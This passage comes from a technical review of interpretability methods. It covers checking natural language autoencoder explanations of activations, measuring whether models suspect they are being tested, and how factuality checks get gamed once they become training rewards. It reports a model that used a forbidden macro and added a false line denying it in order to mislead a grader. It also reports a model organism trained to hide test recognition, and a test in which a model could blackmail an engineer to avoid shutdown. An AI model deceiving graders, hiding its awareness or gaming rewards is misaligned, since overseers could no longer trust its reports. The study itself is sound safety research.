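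Two further tests can narrow this down. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) tests whether steering still works when the added vector is only as large as the change that occurs naturally between matched inputs. The paper's clearest positive result came from writing a new value into a model's activations, after which the model applied the next step of a known calculation to that value. The edit did not contain the result of that step, so the effect is much harder to explain as the promotion of a word.

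An intervention that has no effect is less informative than one that has an effect. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) reports experiments on whether a model's explanation of its answer depends on a planted cue, and lists possible reasons why an intervention might have no effect. The cue may lie along a direction the researchers did not test, in a form that simple edits cannot disturb, or in another component.

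Claim (d) is that the model expects a list of colleagues after "Dahl then thanked". Some general evidence supports the weaker reading of this claim, that the activation only carries information about what usually comes next. In Vitenko's experiments, 43.6% of explanations taken just before a paragraph starting with "Wait" contained that word, compared with 1.7% before ordinary paragraphs. NLA explanations can evidently contain real information about the next words, and in this case we can check it by sampling continuations.

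Testing the stronger reading requires editing the explanation. A researcher could change "a list of colleagues" to "a single name", compute the direction, add it at "thanked" and count how many people Dahl thanks in each continuation. Suppose the model writes a list in 21 of 30 continuations normally, 20 with a random vector of the same length, and 5 with the edit. That would be good evidence that the direction controls whether a list follows. The evidence for this particular explanation would be weaker if a hand-written description of some other speech produced the same direction, and stronger if the direction had no effect on an activation whose explanation did not mention a list. In either case, the explanation could still wrongly place the meeting in Bergen, because both versions would contain that error and the experiment would work just as well.

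### Suspecting a test

Claim (e), that the model suspects it is being tested, is harder to check because the suspicion may have no effect on the output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead examined whether three changes altered the share of transcripts whose explanations mentioned a test.

The researchers first compared evaluations with ordinary use. The measure exceeded 5% in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in its responses. The measure also flagged 4% of Claude Code transcripts, which the researchers took as a rough noise level.

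The second change was to steer the activations towards or away from the idea of being tested, which moved the measure as expected. The steering direction came from the difference between a prompt with a statement that the model was being tested and a matched prompt without one. The researchers also looked at nine safety tests from an earlier audit. Six showed almost no sign of suspicion before steering. In the other three, subtracting more of the direction steadily reduced both the mentions of testing in explanations and the model's own remarks about being tested.

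The third change, making the prompts more realistic, never raised the measure. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted to identify it. The researchers did not change the system prompts, so some clues may have remained.

The measure therefore moves in the right direction, but it isn't calibrated. On a test in which the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, the NLA measure detected suspicion of being tested less often than Opus 4.6 openly mentioned it. The researchers had explained only 50 tokens of responses that were thousands of tokens long. Explaining more tokens would raise every measured rate, even though the model would be no more suspicious.

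Probe scores are also hard to interpret. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that linear probes separated benchmark questions from real user prompts in every model tested, with scores above 0.7 at the best layer. Random probes scored lower, so the signal is specific. But benchmark questions also differ from user prompts in style and subject, and a probe could detect those differences even in a model that does not represent being tested.

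Labels for individual transcripts would help most. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a marker in its final response when it recognises a test, without mentioning this in its reasoning. Researchers can then check each transcript's explanations against whether the marker appears. System prompts that suggest or deny a test strongly affect whether it appears, as they should. But the model may have learned to mark prompts that look like tests, which is close to recognising a test but perhaps not the same. The training may also have made this recognition unusually easy to find. Šekrst and Geld point out that a production model has no planted truth of this kind to check against.

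A researcher could place the committee minutes below exam instructions in one version and inside an ordinary email thread in another, then compare explanations of the activation at "thanked". If mentions of a test were equally common in both, (e) would probably be a stray claim. If they were much more common with the exam instructions, the verbalizer would be responding to something relevant. The researcher still wouldn't know whether the original minutes, which had no such instructions, had made the model suspicious.

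A similar claim is easier to test when the suspicion should change what the model does. While auditing Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's researchers found that in one case the model used a macro, a kind of programming shortcut, after being told not to, and added a line to its code declaring that it had not. The NLA explanations described this line as a way to mislead a grader. The code shows that the declaration was false, but not why the model wrote it. Researchers could rerun the task with a prompt that rules out any grading and count how often the false line appears. If it became much rarer or almost never appeared, that would support the explanation, unless the new prompt had also made the model less likely to use a macro.

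## What happens when a check becomes a training reward

A check that works well as a measurement can be a bad training reward. Its occasional mistakes add some noise when researchers only measure with it, but training a model to score well on it also strengthens whatever triggers those mistakes. Summarization researchers found several ways for a summary to gain factuality points without being better, and similar effects have since appeared in explanations of activations.

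### Copying the source

A summarizer can become more faithful by copying more of the article. To control for this in *Faithful or Extractive?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021) measured coverage, the percentage of a summary's words that also occur in the source. They sorted a dataset's training examples into four groups by the coverage of their reference summaries and trained one summarizer on each group, with no method for improving faithfulness. Three annotators judged each summarizer's output for 200 articles. The results below are for Gigaword, a collection of news headlines, and the last column is the average share of annotators who called a summary faithful.

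| Summarizer | Coverage | Faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Group with least copying | 50.3% | 71.8% |
| Second group | 60.6% | 79.5% |
| Third group | 73.6% | 86.7% |
| Group with most copying | 86.9% | 89.2% |
| All training data | 76.1% | 83.3% |
| All data, with Loss Truncation | 79.6% | 87.2% |
| All data, with a link checker | 78.2% | 86.3% |

The first four rows form a curve showing how faithful a summarizer becomes as it learns from more copied text. The last two rows are published methods for improving faithfulness. Loss Truncation drops training examples that the model predicts badly. The other method uses a check as a training signal. The model that tests grammatical links between words marks the unsupported words in reference summaries, and the summarizer learns only from the rest.

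Both methods beat ordinary training by three to four points, but neither did better than the control at the same level of coverage. Drawing a straight line between the control's third and fourth groups gives 87.8% and 87.5% at the two methods' coverage levels. Ladhak and colleagues call an improvement over the control's curve "effective faithfulness", and conclude that most of the reported gains came from copying.

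The Gigaword figures support a weaker conclusion. Ordinary training falls almost four points below the curve, and the two methods' extra copying should add less than one point to their scores. With 200 articles, differences of two or three points could also be noise. The experiment does show that a higher faithfulness score means little without a control for copying. Three automatic metrics, including FactCC, also gave higher average scores to summarizers that copied more, so training on any of these metrics would probably encourage copying.

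It does seem possible to make summaries more faithful without copying more. Ladhak and colleagues retrained FactCC on their annotations, then picked whichever of the four control summarizers' outputs had the most new wording among those FactCC judged faithful. The chosen summaries were 84.2% faithful at a coverage of 64.6%, compared with about 82% on the curve at the same coverage.

### Obvious and repeated claims

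Scores that check each claim separately have a different weakness. In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained models to exploit FActScore, which measures the share of a biography's claims that Wikipedia supports. They wrote a few biographies in two deliberately bad styles, one stating only obvious facts about the person and the other repeating easy facts in new words. They then used Mistral-7B to generate more examples of each style, and fine-tuned Mistral-7B and the much weaker GPT-2 on those examples.

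| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with CORE |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, normal | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral, obvious facts | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral, repeated facts | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, obvious facts | 82.2% | 0.7% |

Biographies from GPT-2, a 2019 model, easily outscored Mistral's normal ones because they stated almost nothing. Adding enough filler also made a set of biographies outscore the originals, even after about half of their true claims had been made false.

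CORE is a filter that runs between splitting a text into claims and checking them. It removes claims that follow from statements true of almost anyone, such as "this person exists". It gives each remaining claim c the weight −log P(c | obvious statements), so surprising claims weigh more. It then picks the set with the largest total weight among sets where no claim entails another, and only the claims in that set count towards the score.

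For the committee minutes, claims (a), (b) and (c) score two out of three. Adding "the text is in English", "the text mentions people" and "something happened" would raise the score to five out of six, and CORE should bring it back to two out of three. If the explanation claims that the meeting was in Bergen, CORE would also drop "there was a meeting", because the Bergen claim entails it. A splitting model could then no longer earn credit for the true half of a false claim.

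Someone still has to decide which claims are obvious. "The text is in English" is uninformative when all the texts are English web pages, but it would be informative if the model were about to switch languages.

### Phrases that fool the checker

Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, looked for wording that raises scores regardless of the source text. They tested six metrics, including QuestEval, a version of SummaC, MiniCheck and a prompted language model, GPT-4o-mini. They searched the highest-scoring summaries for word pairs that were unusually common in them, and one they found was "document discusses".

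Ramprasad and Wallace then submitted "the document discusses" as a complete summary. SummaC, MiniCheck and two other trained checkers scored this unfinished sentence more than 0.2 points higher on average than the real summaries. Adding a similar stock phrase to a real summary raised its score by 0.1–0.15, about as much as correcting its factual errors by hand. In one example, which they describe as cherry-picked, this raised MiniCheck's score for the claim that water has a "structural memory" from 0.005 to 0.49.

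Another experiment suggests that such errors are concentrated in summaries whose surface features are misleading. Ramprasad and Wallace trained a small classifier to predict human verdicts from features such as word overlap, and called a summary hard if the classifier was confidently wrong about it. All six metrics did worse on hard summaries. Part of this drop follows from the definition, since any metric that partly relies on the same features will do worse where they mislead. But training a model on a metric rewards it for producing false summaries that look right on the surface.

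The prompted GPT-4o-mini was the most robust, and the stock phrases barely affected it, but it sometimes relied on its own knowledge instead of the article. Given an article altered to contain a falsehood, it rated a factually true summary above one that matched the article in 3.1% of cases, compared with 0.2% for similar mistakes with unaltered articles. Even at this low rate, a verbalizer training against such a judge might learn to add well-known facts that fit the topic.

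### Rewarding true claims

These experiments on summaries mostly demonstrate that loopholes exist. For explanations, *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* reports what happened when a judge model's verdict became part of the reward. For each activation, Claude Opus 4.8 read the source text, four sampled continuations and the verbalizer's eight candidate explanations. It gave each explanation a score s from 1 to 9, and the reward for reconstruction increased by

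β(s − 5)/4, with β = 0.0213.

A score of 9 added 0.0213 to the reward, and a score of 1 subtracted the same amount. Bazzani and Mossing chose β so that the judge's scores accounted for about half of the variation in reward.

The judge's instructions were meant to prevent empty answers. Specific, correct claims earned high credit, and false claims brought heavy penalties. Vague but true claims, such as "this is a text about a topic", earned almost nothing. Uncheckable claims, like (e), did not count. A score of 9 required every claim to be specific and correct.

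Even so, the explanations became vague when the reward applied throughout training. For a page listing an indie music release, the ordinary NLA described a do-it-yourself indie music blog in Washington DC. The NLA with the extra reward wrote "Music listing involving release or artist context with informal update elements". This NLA made fewer false claims, but Bazzani and Mossing attribute this to vaguer and more hedged writing, not to better information.

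The instructions leave room for vagueness because they penalize a wrong guess more than silence. Suppose a correct detail earns 1 point, a false one loses 2, and a vague statement earns 0.1. Naming the city then scores better on average than staying vague only if the verbalizer is right more than 70% of the time. The Claude NLA was right about details far less often than that. The reward for names found in the source text has a similar loophole.

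Some vagueness is an improvement. If the activation at "thanked" holds only the idea of a Norwegian city, "a city in Norway" is a better explanation than "Bergen". Vagueness becomes a problem when the verbalizer also drops details it could have recovered, and an accuracy score can't distinguish the two kinds of vagueness.

Bazzani and Mossing then trained three NLAs normally for 500 iterations and added the judge's reward for 50 more, gradually increasing its weight over the first 25 of those. Claim accuracy improved substantially. Vagueness, as rated by Opus, rose only from 3.2 to 3.6. The one clear drawback was that explanations less often mentioned concepts that the researchers had injected into the model's activations.

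That drawback matters for auditing. If researchers inject the idea of the sea while the model reads the committee minutes, a correct explanation should mention the sea, although nothing in the minutes supports it. A verbalizer that has learned to stay close to the text may leave it out. It could also leave out claim (e), about the model's suspicions. The judge doesn't penalize that claim, but in a short explanation it takes space from claims that could earn credit.

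### Rewarding grounded claims

Dingeto tried rewarding explanations for grounding instead of truth, using Anthropic's released NLA for Qwen-2.5-7B. The reward measured how much the reconstruction depended on each clause of an explanation. Training the verbalizer on the best-scoring of several attempts raised the reward, and so did reinforcement learning.

Dingeto then ran the separate audit that changes one claim at a time. At a threshold of 0.02, 4.2% of specific claims were grounded before the extra training, 4.6% after training on the best attempts, and 4.2% after reinforcement learning. The 0.4-point difference is well within the margin of error of about one point. Results at higher thresholds changed just as little.

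Statistics on the explanations indicated that the verbalizer had instead merged and repackaged the units that the reward counted. It could do this because it controlled how its own text was divided. Suppose an explanation has three clauses, and altering any one of them lowers the reconstruction score by 0.008. None passes a threshold of 0.02. If the verbalizer joins them into one clause, altering that clause might lower the score by 0.024, so it passes, although the explanation contains the same facts as before.

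Even if the grounding reward had succeeded, it would not have guaranteed true explanations. A reconstruction can depend on false words, and an edit can make an explanation less truthful while its reconstruction score stays high.

Dingeto also tried rewarding truth directly on Pythia-160M, after training that model to keep chosen words readable, but this did not make the verbalizer more precise. Across versions of the reconstructor, 44–63% of the words the verbalizer stated were true, while a probe that recovered as many words reached about 80% precision. These explanations follow a fixed template, which leaves less room for the hedging that Bazzani and Mossing saw.

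Another result suggests how much accuracy can improve without hedging. When one judge picked the most truthful of five explanations, a different judge found that the share of false claims fell only from 74.7% to 68.8%, with specificity held constant. Training can produce explanations that five samples don't include, but if a reward reduces false claims far more than this, it would be sensible to check first whether the explanations have become vaguer.

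### Repetition after several rounds

AVPO, which writes out the text behind an activation before anyone asks a question, shows a different side effect. Zhao and colleagues based 35% of the reward on gist questions, 35% on detail questions, and 30% on matching names and numbers. Each round of preference training made the best of several versions of a text more likely relative to the worst, and the next round started from the resulting verbalizer.

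The results below are for verbalizers built from the same model whose activations they describe. Accuracy is the average of the gist and detail scores. An output counts as highly repetitive if at least half of its four-token sequences are repeats.

| Model | Preference rounds | Accuracy | Highly repetitive | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 | 45.8% | 0.6% | 27 words |
| | 1 | 51.1% | 16.3% | 43 words |
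| | 4 | 60.8% | 28.4% | 49 words |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0 | 47.3% | 0.3% | 26 words |
| | 1 | 52.3% | 30.1% | 39 words |
| | 4 | 58.7% | 55.5% | 47 words |

Repetition increased even though Zhao and colleagues never used a highly repetitive version as the preferred one. In a related experiment with Qwen3-4B, training only on the preferred versions left repetition at 0.6%, while preference training with the same reward raised it to 4.6%. So the verbalizer probably did not learn repetition by imitating the preferred versions. Preference training widens the gap in probability between the preferred and rejected versions, and this can also make other texts more likely, including ones that were neither preferred nor rejected in training.

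Zhao and colleagues consider some repetition tolerable if the information survives. Fewer than 1% of outputs were identical to the output for another text, so the verbalizers did not fall back on one generic answer. But repetition sometimes destroyed information. After one round, the Llama verbalizer got worse at detail questions about Wikipedia passages, and highly repetitive outputs accounted for about 70% of the decline.

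Accuracy also fell on facts that the reward rarely covered. On the fictitious medical cases, four rounds lowered the Llama verbalizer's accuracy on the patient's sex from 96% to 70%, and its accuracy on age, allowing an error of two years, from 49% to 27%.

At least part of the gain in gist was real. On 250 harmful requests unlike the training texts, the score for identifying what the user wanted rose from 0.64 to 0.77. Qwen3-32B had supplied the training rewards, but GPT-4.1-mini graded this test, so the improvement did not depend on using the same grader, though Qwen3-32B still produced the answers from the verbalizer's text.

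When Zhao and colleagues also tried BERTScore as the only reward, repetition didn't increase, but gist and detail scores fell slightly and BERTScore itself barely moved. A reward that is hard to game can still be useless if it measures the wrong thing. Rewarding gist alone raised the gist score from 0.254 to 0.363, while BERTScore fell from 0.424 to 0.348.

### Safeguards

A researcher who rewards accuracy should therefore measure specificity and coverage at the same time. Suppose a good explanation of the committee minutes should contain five facts: the election, Oslo, the date, Ingrid Dahl's name and the thanks that follow. Four possible explanations compare as follows:

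| Explanation | Supported claims | Facts covered | Longest copied run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims (a), (b) and (c) | 2 of 3 | 2 of 5 | 2 words |
| The same, plus three obvious truths | 5 of 6 | 2 of 5 | 2 words |
| "An organisation in northern Europe filled a post" | 3 of 3 | 0 of 5 | 1 word |
| The first sentence of the minutes | 4 of 4 | 4 of 5 | 14 words |

Coverage exposes the padded and vague explanations, but the copied one does well on both measures, so catching it requires a separate check. Coverage can also penalize a verbalizer for omitting facts that the activation no longer holds. Comparing explanations of the same activations before and after the extra training avoids this problem. The target model hasn't changed, so any loss of coverage comes from the verbalizer.

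Researchers could adapt Ladhak and colleagues' control for copying to vagueness. A language model could rewrite the original explanations at several levels of vagueness, without seeing the source text, and a judge could measure accuracy at each level. If the rewritten explanations are as accurate as those from the verbalizer trained with the reward, at the same level of vagueness, then the training improved accuracy no more than hedging would have.

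At least one check should stay out of training, and it should differ substantially from the reward. Dingeto's audit was informative because it changed single claims, while the reward counted clauses. The accuracy gain that Bazzani and Mossing report was measured less independently, because Opus 4.8 both supplied the reward and graded the claims afterwards. Their test with injected concepts was less similar to the reward, and it revealed the loss of sensitivity. An independent reconstructor can provide such a check for private codes.

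Using a check to decide when to stop training makes it less useful for evaluating the trained model. Zhao and colleagues chose the number of training rounds by question-answering accuracy on validation texts, but the reward already favoured that accuracy. Accuracy kept rising along with repetition, so the rule selected the Mistral verbalizer whose outputs were highly repetitive more than half the time.

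Limiting how long a reward applies also helps, since even the ordinary reconstruction reward can be applied for too long, but no single limit suits every purpose. In one of Bazzani and Mossing's tests, Qwen3-8B answered maths problems immediately, and a judge checked whether the explanation contained a plausible method, such as Vieta's formula. Scores on this test rose for the first 100 iterations and then declined, while reconstruction kept improving. Tests with secret words and injected concepts continued to improve for most of training, so stopping at 100 iterations would have helped the maths audit but harmed the others. Another option is to change the reconstruction reward, as Flow-NLA does.

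The best stopping point also differs between models. After one AVPO round, a Qwen3-4B verbalizer for Mistral's activations went from 41.1% to 50.3% accuracy, and 2% of its outputs were highly repetitive. Four more rounds raised accuracy to 63.8%, but also raised the share of highly repetitive outputs to 30%. Stopping after the first round would have kept about 40% of the accuracy gain and avoided most of the repetition. With Mistral's own verbalizer, 30% of outputs were already highly repetitive after the first round, so even one round was too many, and only a direct measure of repetition would have revealed this.
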